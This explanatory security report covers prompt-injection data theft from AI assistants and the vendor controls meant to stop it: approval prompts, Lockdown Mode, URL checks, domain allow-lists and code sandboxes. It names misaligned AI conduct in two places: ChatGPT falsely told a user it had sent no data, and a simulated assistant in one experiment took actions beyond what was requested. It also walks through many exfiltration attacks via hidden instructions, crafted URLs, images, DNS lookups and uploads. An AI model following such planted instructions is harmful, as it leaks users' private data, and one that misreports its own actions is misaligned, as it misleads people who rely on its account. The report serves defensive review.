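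Slack's later documentation is less strict. In its developer guide, *Connecting an MCP server to the Slackbot MCP Client*, Slack says that users must authorise calls to third-party tools, including those that only read. But users can choose "Always allow", which ends the prompts for that tool. In the current help page for users, Slack says that Slackbot can use all of a connected app's tools by default. The menu starts at "Always allow", and the user can change it to "Needs approval" or "Blocked". The two documents conflict on whether Slackbot needs approval before it first uses a newly connected tool, but under both, a tool can write repeatedly without a new confirmation. An administrator can check what happens by connecting a test account and asking Slackbot to make a harmless change.

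An administrator's control over apps also depends on the customer's Slack plan. Enterprise organisations always require approval for apps. On smaller plans, approval is a setting, and members can install apps themselves when it is off. Only Enterprise Grid and Enterprise+ customers can control access by server, type of tool or individual tool, according to Slack's help page for administrators. On other plans, installing an app makes all its tools available, and an administrator can't block the tools that write data while keeping the rest.

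Where these controls exist, they rely on a label that the tool's own developer supplies. In its Marketplace rules, Slack tells developers to label each tool as read-only or not, and it sorts the tools by that label. It treats an unlabeled tool as one that writes, which is the safer assumption. Slack can also reject apps with misleading descriptions. But the developer owns the server and could change what a tool does after the review without changing its label. Atlassian warns its customers about this kind of change, known as a "rug pull".

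A user can have up to five MCP servers active at once. Each one may add an untrusted input, a private data source and a way to send data out, so five approvals that were each reasonable alone can together create many new paths for data theft.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a more drastic measure, an optional ChatGPT setting that simultaneously disables many features that could let data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts.

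OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic. Software outside the model turns the tools off, so the protection doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes:

- ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so reading a page sends no request to the site's owner.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
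- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks, are off.
- Users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although it can still work on files that the user uploads.

These limits add to OpenAI's existing protections, including its check on the web addresses that ChatGPT requests.

Connected apps are more complicated. On personal and self-managed Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any writing that conflicts with its protections. In a managed workspace, it doesn't automatically disable apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI ranks the options for them by risk:

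| OpenAI's rank | App action | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any action by an untrusted app | Administrators should enable only apps they trust |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when many people, or unknown people, could see the result | An attacker may be able to see it |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Riskier than reading, because it has side effects |
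| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | A less likely exit, but a source of sensitive data |
| Medium | Searching an index that administrators manage | Avoids some live requests, but can still expose sensitive data |

OpenAI advises against the high-risk actions, recommends caution with the others, and ranks none as low-risk. This ranking is more useful than dividing actions into reading and writing because it accounts for who can see the result. Commenting on an internal ticket and commenting on a customer's ticket may use the same tool, but the customer's ticket belongs in the high-risk group. An administrator who enables Lockdown Mode but leaves ticket comments on has closed off browsing, but data can still leave by the route Cato used.

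Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which has its own settings. It leaves memory, file uploads and conversation sharing unchanged, and a user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat. Hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI says that data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. It has published no test results for the setting in either document, so the case for it rests on its design, which is strong where it removes routes for data to leave but weak for the apps that remain.

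### What a person needs to see before approving

For the remaining ways data can leave, most vendors rely on asking the user for approval. This works only if the user can tell a harmful request from an ordinary one, and a prompt like "Allow this action?" gives them no way to do that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes people who receive such prompts as "essentially guessing". OpenAI's guide for security managers recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, instead of only the name of a familiar service.

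Before the assistant sends a message, the user should see every recipient and the whole text. For a web request, the user should see the full address, which Slack AI had hidden behind a few words of link text. The assistant's software should take these details directly from the tool call. If the model writes the description itself, an attacker who has misled the model may also control what the user reads. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action.

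A coding assistant's approval prompt can be accurate and still give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

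Designers also have to decide which actions need no approval, and a mistake there can make the other limits ineffective. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking, presumably because this seemed harmless. In May 2026, Willison described how such an email could contain an image hosted elsewhere. When the user opened the email, the request for the image sent data to the attacker.

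### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its coding assistant, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

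Anthropic compared people with "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, since it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Still, real customers' behaviour supports the result. They approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses the checks. The 97 percent figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped looking, because most commands are safe and most of those approvals were probably correct. The decline over the course of a session is better evidence.

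The automated reviewer makes mistakes too. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7 percent of the artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, studied five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed fully combined little work for the user, precise rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model.

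### Keeping prompts for important actions

Anthropic's data show that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks and 3 percent of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans, which gives some support to the common argument that approval still works if the assistant asks rarely and only about serious matters. But users may reject a plan because it is poor engineering, which doesn't mean they would notice a theft. And if they approve a plan before the assistant opens a malicious ticket, they do so without knowing what the ticket contains.

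Yan's experiment is a reason for caution. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

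The advance rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them blocked fewer of the excessive actions. The difference from approving everything was 20 percentage points, with a likely range of 8 to 32. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

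This result shows that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful, and that many users will choose "ask" when a firm "never" would protect them better. Rare prompts may still help, since 11 prompts for 18 actions is still a lot. The three designs also differed in other ways, so Yan compares them only as wholes. The simulated assistant overreached on its own, with no attacker trying to make a request look normal.

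The administrator can make some of those decisions for them. If the administrator has blocked the support assistant's sandbox from the network, nobody needs a prompt about it. Replies to customers are harder, since they are part of the job. A prompt could appear only when the assistant has read internal documents or billing records in the same session, and show the full reply next to the customer's name. Anthropic has done something similar to prevent data theft in Claude Code. Its automated reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

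## Controlling which web addresses the assistant can request

Almost every assistant can display a link, show an image or open a web page, and any of these can send private data to whoever runs the server. Researchers have found dozens of such flaws in AI products since 2023, according to security researcher Johann Rehberger's post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red. Web requests are too frequent for a person to approve each one, so vendors have built software that decides which addresses the assistant may request.

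### How an address carries data

A URL, or web address, contains a domain, which identifies the site, followed by a path and often a query, a string of values after a question mark. When someone searches a shop's website for shoes, the browser usually puts "shoes" in the query, and the shop's server reads it there. The server receives the full path and query with every request, and most sites log them. Encryption hides the path and query from others on the network but not from the server.

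The Slack AI attack relied on this. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that data can leak this way even if the assistant's visible answer contains nothing sensitive.

The program that makes the request determines which controls can stop it:

| Request | Program that makes it | What the user has to do | Where a control can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in an answer | The user's browser | Click the link | The software that displays the answer |
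| An image in an answer | The user's browser or app | Nothing, once the answer appears | The display software or the browser's own rules |
| A page the assistant opens | Usually the vendor's server | Nothing | The software that carries out tool calls |

Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the interface turns into headings, links and pictures. The browser requests a linked page only when the user clicks the link, but it requests a picture automatically when the interface displays the answer.

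When the assistant opens a page itself, the request usually comes from the vendor's data centre, so neither the browser's rules nor a filter on the company's network affects it. Other software can also request an address that the model has written. For example, a chat service may do so to fetch a link preview, and an office program may do so while processing a new document in the background.

### Content-security policies and lists of trusted domains

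A content-security policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The rules can include a list of domains from which the browser may load images, and the browser blocks images from anywhere else. Because the browser enforces the policy, the policy still works when an injection has completely misled the model.

Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to fix a vulnerability in Bing Chat. Rehberger had reported that an image in an answer could send data out without the user clicking anything, and the policy generally prevented images from loading. He reported the same problem to OpenAI, which at first showed little interest in fixing it.

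A content-security policy generally doesn't stop the user from clicking a link to another site, and it can't control requests that come from the vendor's servers. Even for images, its protection depends on which domains it allows, and several vendors have allowed one that an attacker could use.

Salesforce did this in Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes an attack that Sasi Levi and the security firm Noma Security reported in September 2025. The attacker's instructions arrived through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets strangers submit sales enquiries through a web form. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, the assistant added an image to its answer and put the email addresses of sales contacts in the image's URL.

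Salesforce's policy blocked images from unknown domains, but it still allowed one whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received the data in their server's log. Salesforce corrected the list, then added a feature called Trusted URLs that prevents its agents from generating links to untrusted domains. This feature also covers links that a user might click, which correcting the list alone would not have done.

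A domain on the allowlist can be dangerous even when its owner is reputable. In January 2026 PromptArmor reported an attack on the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email app. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one message made the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones.

Superhuman's policy allowed images from the Google Docs domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A form there can save data sent in an ordinary page request, so when the browser tried to load the supposed image, it submitted the stolen text to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as high priority and issued a fix.

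Google made a similar mistake in Antigravity, its coding tool, where an allow-list restricted the sites that the assistant's browser could visit. In November 2025 PromptArmor found that the default list included a public service where anyone could create an web address and read the requests sent to it. In PromptArmor's demonstration, instructions hidden on a web page led the assistant to collect credentials and code from the user's project and send them to that service. Google had already publicly listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity, and the company said it was working on fixes.

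All three products enforced the list correctly. The mistake was judging a domain by its reputation or owner rather than by who can read the data the site receives. Who can read that data can also change after an administrator approves the domain, because the registration can lapse or the owner can add a service that stores visitors' data.

### Anthropic's rule on where an address came from

Anthropic took a different approach with its web fetch tool, which it released to developers in September 2025. The tool lets its model, Claude, read web pages and PDFs. Anthropic's software fetches an address only if that address has already appeared in the conversation from a permitted source, and it refuses addresses that Claude has constructed itself.

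This blocks the usual form of data theft through URLs on any site, without a list of bad domains. An attacker can put an ordinary address in an email, but can't include a secret they don't know. Claude would have to add the secret, which would create a new address that the tool won't fetch.

The original rule permitted addresses from the user's messages, from tools that the developer's application ran, and from earlier searches and page fetches. It excluded addresses from Anthropic's code-execution tools, presumably because Claude could have used code to construct them. Anthropic still warned of some risk and recommended the tool only for trusted environments or data that wasn't sensitive.

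Willison thought this was a good defence against common attacks but saw a weakness in how it treated the user's messages. Many applications paste emails or documents into those messages, so an address written by a stranger can pass as one the user supplied. Fetching that address leaks little by itself, because it contains no private data, but it can lead Claude to a page with more malicious instructions.

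A more serious gap came from letting Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could generate links for Claude to choose from, and its choices would reveal information about the user. Every request satisfied the rule because each address had appeared on an earlier page. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to notice.

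Paul's target was the ordinary Claude chat app, which had private information in its memory of past conversations. A few facts from memory can be enough to identify someone. A reviewer might easily overlook this risk and consider the assistant safe because the user hasn't connected a mailbox or any files.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it didn't pay Paul a reward. It fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. According to Willison, the tool in the chat app now opens only addresses that the user has entered or that Claude's search tool has returned. As a result, Claude can no longer move through a website by following its links.

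Anthropic had publicly documented the permission ten months before Paul exploited it. A reviewer could have found the problem by asking who controls each permitted source of addresses, because whoever writes a web page controls the links on it.

Developers can also restrict the tool to named domains. Willison considers this much stronger protection if none of those domains can pass data to an attacker. He called finding such domains "a tricky proposition", and the Superhuman attack four months later showed why. The restriction is most practical for an assistant that needs only a few sites, such as one that answers questions from its company's public manuals.

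### OpenAI's check against public addresses

OpenAI took nearly three years to reach its current defence. It added a first check to ChatGPT in December 2023 without explaining how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways round the check and presented some at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2024. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025 and published the design in January 2026.

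OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but found this inadequate, partly because many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. If the software checks only the first domain, it can approve a request that starts on a trusted domain and ends on the attacker's server.

The company also argued that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, which supports that concern.

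OpenAI therefore checks the exact address:

1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT can load the page or image without asking.
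4. If it isn't, the software either tells the model to try a different site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

An address that was already public independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. If the model adds a customer's name to a public address, the result is almost certainly an address the crawler hasn't seen. This also helps with redirects, because adding private data to a forwarding link changes that link too. ChatGPT makes an exception for addresses the user types into the chat, which Rehberger understands to count as safe for the rest of the session.

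When a link fails the check, the user may see a warning, titled "Check this link is safe", that OpenAI hasn't verified the link and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. The user can see the address, then copy or open it. But a long address can be hard to read, and a user may not recognise private data in it.

OpenAI calls this defence Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says it also covers pages and bookmarks opened in Atlas, the company's web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Covering searches is useful because a search query can carry private data, just as a page address can. Canvas and ChatGPT's apps use a related method, in which a sandbox detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

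According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. One of OpenAI's examples shows why this second defence is necessary. In 2025 outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a routine email about a company reorganisation and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside service. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that filters for malicious text usually miss messages like this.

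OpenAI and Rehberger acknowledge that an assistant can still leak small amounts of information by choosing which public addresses to open. Rehberger suggests making this harder by storing each response for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either of these. Safe Url also doesn't check whether a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions.

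For an assistant that has to read the open web, OpenAI's check is probably the strongest of these controls, because nothing written in a conversation can add an address to the index. Anthropic's rule is easier for a smaller company to copy because it doesn't require crawling the web, but it depends on correctly identifying where each address in the conversation came from. A broad list of trusted domains is weaker than both. Avoiding live requests, as Lockdown Mode does by using cached pages, is safer than all three. This ranking is based on how the controls work, because the companies have not published comparable success rates.

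### Microsoft Copilot's repeated leaks

Microsoft has several assistants named Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's email, calendar and files, while Copilot Personal is for consumers. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed four sets of flaws that let data leave these products. The table gives each flaw's CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

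| Name and disclosure date | CVE number | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | Instructions in an email led Copilot to put private data in a URL | Microsoft had released a fix by the disclosure date |
| SearchLeak, 15 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | An image loaded too early, and Bing passed the request on | Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June 2026 and had a patch in place by the disclosure date |
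| CoSnitch, 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301 | Copilot opened an address it had constructed from private data | Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (images), 3 December 2026 | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing fetched an image address containing private data | Microsoft patched it on 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak (generated files), 3 December 2026 | CVE-2026-124132 | Background processing requested a link inside a new document | Microsoft patched it on 11 November 2026 |
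| ReLeak (code), 3 December 2026 | CVE-2026-78501 | Code got past the sandbox's network restrictions | Microsoft patched it on 17 September 2026 |

Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim called it the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim's researchers said that the victim did not have to click anything or even open the email (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the data leaked when someone clicked a link, but Aim's account is more reliable because its team built the attack.

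The security firm Varonis discovered SearchLeak, an attack that defeated two of Microsoft's controls against this kind of theft (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search request, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer that included an image whose address contained the title of an email.

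Microsoft's software was supposed to make such an image harmless by turning it into plain text, but did so only after Copilot had finished writing. The interface displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser requested the image before the clean-up began. Varonis recommends cleaning each part of the answer as the interface displays it.

The content-security policy should still have blocked the request, because it allowed images only from listed domains. But Bing was on the list, and its image search could fetch a picture from an address it was given. The browser therefore contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing's server contacted the attacker's. The policy couldn't block this second request because the browser didn't make it. Varonis advises companies to check whether any domain on their lists will fetch an address a user supplies.

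Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), confirms the CVE number and classifies the flaw as command injection, in which software runs an outsider's text as a command. Varonis says Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack of the same name on Copilot Personal that didn't need an image or Bing. A single click on a link could start a Copilot request that the attacker had written. Copilot then read the victim's connected accounts, put what it found into an address, and opened that address with its own page-reading tool. Anthropic's or OpenAI's check should have stopped this, because the full address didn't exist until Copilot built it.

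Varonis warned that these requests looked the same on the network as the ones Copilot made when it opened any other page for a summary. A company monitoring its traffic would therefore have had trouble spotting the theft. Varonis also used a web page to save instructions in Copilot's memory, which could influence later conversations until the user deleted them.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so the repair took about eight months. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and notes that the details of the fix are unknown. Customers therefore can't tell whether Microsoft restricted the page-reading tool or only stopped links from starting requests automatically. If Microsoft only changed how links work, an attacker might still be able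 to use the tool through instructions from another source.

ReLeak again used email to deliver the attack. The team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed it in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). An attacker only had to send the victim an email and wait for the victim to ask Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email. Microsoft's defences against prompt injection failed to block any of the three methods, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

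The image method again used Bing to pass data to an outside server. The Russian report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"; Antipov, 2026) compares it with SearchLeak, which required a click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. Evidently, either a route through Bing had survived that patch or a new one had appeared, and Microsoft closed it in November.

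In the generated-file method, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document with a link containing private data. Microsoft's servers requested the link while processing the file. Antipov reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if no one opened the document. A reviewer who watched only the chat window would have missed it. The third ReLeak flaw came from a failure to isolate running code, which rules about web addresses don't cover.

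The table omits some of Copilot's leaks, including the Copilot Cowork leak of May 2026. It also leaves out flaws that Rehberger found in both the business and consumer versions, including one in which a preview of a web document could carry data out. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft has patched these flaws under CVE-2026-24299.

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers reported any known victims of EchoLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak, but thefts of this kind would be hard to find afterwards because the requests resemble normal use. Microsoft repaired every flaw in the table. The recurring problem was its use of a separate defence for each feature, so Copilot's image display, page reader and file processing could each leak data in a different way.

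### Atlassian Rovo and the web search setting

PromptArmor's attack on Atlassian's Rovo worked even with web search turned off because the page-opening tool remained available. Nothing prevented that tool from opening an address that Rovo had constructed itself.

PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed Markdown images from its own answers, which could provide another way to steal data. Even if an administrator had found a way to disable the page-opening tool, they would still have had to deal with images. When the user reopened the conversation later, it showed Rovo's suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft, so the chat history would have been of little use to an investigator.

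Varonis discovered the other Rovo flaw, which Atlassian fixed in July. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how the attacker's instructions reached Rovo through a link. Rovo's browsing agent then sent company data to the public web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. PromptArmor's attack still worked in August, so even if the July fix blocked malicious links, it evidently did not stop Rovo from sending data to addresses that Rovo constructed.

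### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should first find every program that might request an address the model has written. These programs include the user's browser, the assistant's page-reading tool, image services and anything that processes saved files. For each one, the reviewer needs to know which control applies and whether it acts before the request goes out. If the interface displays answers as the model writes them, a control that waits for the finished answer acts too late.

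If the product uses a list of domains, someone should be responsible for keeping it short and current. Useful questions for each entry are:

- Does the company that requested the entry still own or use the domain?
- Can an outsider create a page, form or log there and read what other people send?
- Will the site redirect a request or fetch another address on a visitor's behalf?
- Does the entry cover a whole group of subdomains when the assistant needs only one?

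A vendor that checks complete addresses should be able to say where the approved ones come from. If it approves addresses found in the conversation, the reviewer should ask whether an email, tool result or web page can supply one. The vendor should also explain whether it checks the address again after each redirect. Developers using Anthropic's web fetch tool should confirm that the July 2026 restriction on following links also applies to their application, since Paul demonstrated the problem in the chat app.

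The reviewer should then find out what happens when an address fails the check. Blocking it is safer than asking the user, especially if warnings are common. Any warning should explain that opening the address may share private data.

Rovo's web search switch shows why an administrator's settings need testing. The reviewer can turn off web access in a test account, ask the assistant to construct and open an address on a server that the company controls, and check the server's log for a request. The address should contain only harmless made-up text. The reviewer should not type the full address, because some products deliberately allow addresses that the user has typed.

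Every version of the product needs the same test, whether it is the website, the desktop program, a phone app or a developer interface. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked OpenAI's early check, so a user could be protected in the browser but not on the phone. Rehberger warns on Embrace The Red that a developer who doesn't know about a company's safeguard may leave it out of a new feature. Approval based on the website alone shouldn't extend to the other apps, and any new way of displaying images, opening pages or saving files should prompt another test.

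## Running code without giving data a way out

Assistants run code because programs can do things that text generation does badly. If a user uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks for averages, a model alone may guess at the figures. With a code tool, it can write and run a short program and report the exact result. The same tool can produce spreadsheets, slides and PDFs. Coding agents also edit software projects, run their tests and install their dependencies.

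Code is also the hardest tool to supervise. When an assistant opens a page, the vendor's software can check the address first, but a program can make many kinds of connections and start other programs that make more. Nobody can list in advance everything that code might do, so the main control has to be on the environment where it runs.

### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox is an environment that limits what code can reach. It restricts which files the code can open and what network connections it can make, and it stops the code from interfering with other programs on the machine. A well-designed sandbox also keeps out credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that would let the code act on other systems.

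File and network restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation for Claude Code warns that an agent with open network access could send out any key it finds in the user's files. If only the network is restricted, the agent could alter system files to give itself network access.

Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a program that forwards requests for other programs. Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy running outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested domain against an allow-list and prompts the user about any new one. According to Anthropic, the restriction also covers every script and program that a command starts.

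This proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the domain name that the code supplies. It doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what the code sends. Anthropic also acknowledges that code may be able to disguise a connection's real destination. A company that needs stronger protection can use its own proxy to decrypt and inspect each request.

### The vendor's servers and the user's own machine

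A sandbox on the vendor's servers and one on the user's computer protect different things. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) compares the company's designs, including the one for Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for general office work.

| Product | Where the code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code tool in the Claude chat app | A container, or isolated workspace, on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for that session, but nothing on the user's computer |
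| Claude Code with its sandbox on | The user's computer, under limits set by the operating system | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and approved domains |
| Claude Cowork on the desktop | A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the user's computer | Folders the user has connected, and approved domains |

Code in a hosted sandbox can't access the user's computer, but it can still work on anything the user uploads or the assistant retrieves. A local coding agent can access much more. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the whole computer except certain blocked folders. The sandbox applies only to shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

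A reviewer may not be able to tell from a product's name where code runs. Cowork also has cloud sessions, which according to Anthropic run on its servers and by default can't reach private addresses on a company's network. The web version of Claude Code normally runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. If a customer runs those sessions on its own servers instead, Anthropic says the customer becomes responsible for isolation, egress control and the credentials for its code.

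A local agent can also run an attacker's code before the user has agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this kind about Claude Code. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a command that an attacker had put in those settings would run immediately. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings.

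### Blocking name lookups as well as connections

Before a program can contact a website by name, it has to look up the site's numeric address. The domain name system (DNS) does this by passing the name from server to server until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. The owner can see the name in the request, so code can send data out by putting it in the name, much as it could with a URL. This works even in a sandbox that blocks connections, if the sandbox permits DNS lookups.

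Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this flaw in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections, but lookups still worked. To demonstrate the risk, the security firm built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, Check Point's server received the patient's identity and ChatGPT's medical assessment.

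ChatGPT didn't ask for approval, and when the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it hadn't. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed that the sandbox couldn't send anything out, so it didn't treat the transfer as one that needed consent. The assistant's account of where data went is therefore poor evidence, and a reviewer needs network records.

The instructions could come from a custom assistant, as in the demonstration, or from a prompt the victim had copied from a website. The route also worked in both directions, so an outsider could send commands into the sandbox and receive the results without either passing through the model's safety checks. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published on 30 March. Check Point does not describe what OpenAI changed.

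BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports the same weakness in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that developers use to let their agents run code. The security company found that code in the service's Sandbox mode could still look up public domain names, although AWS had advertised the mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

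AWS took more than seven months to close the route:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the flaw |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deployed a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS told BeyondTrust it had withdrawn the fix and was working on a sturdier one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decided to change its documentation instead of the product |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
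| 15 April 2026 | AWS closed the route |

AWS told BeyondTrust that the service was operating as expected and needed lookups to reach S3, Amazon's file storage. That explains why lookups were on, but a customer who had read "no external access" could not have guessed that they were. AWS had also rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, a high score for behavior it described as expected. Parts of BeyondTrust's article predate the April repair and still describe the flaw as unfixed.

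The name "Sandbox mode" still suggests more isolation than the mode provides. AWS's *Resource management* now describes it as providing "limited external network access". AWS's automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter that uses Sandbox mode or has open internet access. To pass, an interpreter must connect to the customer's own private network, which takes more work to set up but lets the customer control lookups and connections.

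Filtering DNS lookups isn't enough, because code can connect directly to an IP address. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design, lists this as a remaining gap in its own filter. The safer rule is to block all traffic from the sandbox, including lookups, and then permit only what the task needs. If web requests go through a proxy, the sandboxed code needs no lookups of its own, because the proxy can check each name against the allow-list and look up only those on it.

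### Who can receive data at an allowed destination

Even a correctly enforced allow-list can let data out if the attacker can receive it at a permitted destination. The lists for web pages and images had this weakness too, but it is worse for code because code can upload whole files and log in to services.

In October 2025, Rehberger found a way to send data out through the code tool in the Claude chat app. The tool's default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to the sites where programmers download ready-made code, but also to Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that this API also accepts file uploads and stores them in whichever account the request's key belongs to. The sandbox checked that the request was going to Anthropic but didn't check whose account would receive the file.

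In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file, then uploaded it to an account Rehberger controlled. He suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Within an hour, Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting programme. On 30 October it reversed that decision, said the programme did cover this kind of data theft, and blamed a process error. Rehberger's objection to the first answer seems right. A better-trained model would have made the attack less likely, but the network settings allowed uploads to a stranger's account.

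The reversal did not lead to a quick fix. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the new product had the same weakness. After a user connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a file with hidden instructions, Cowork sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

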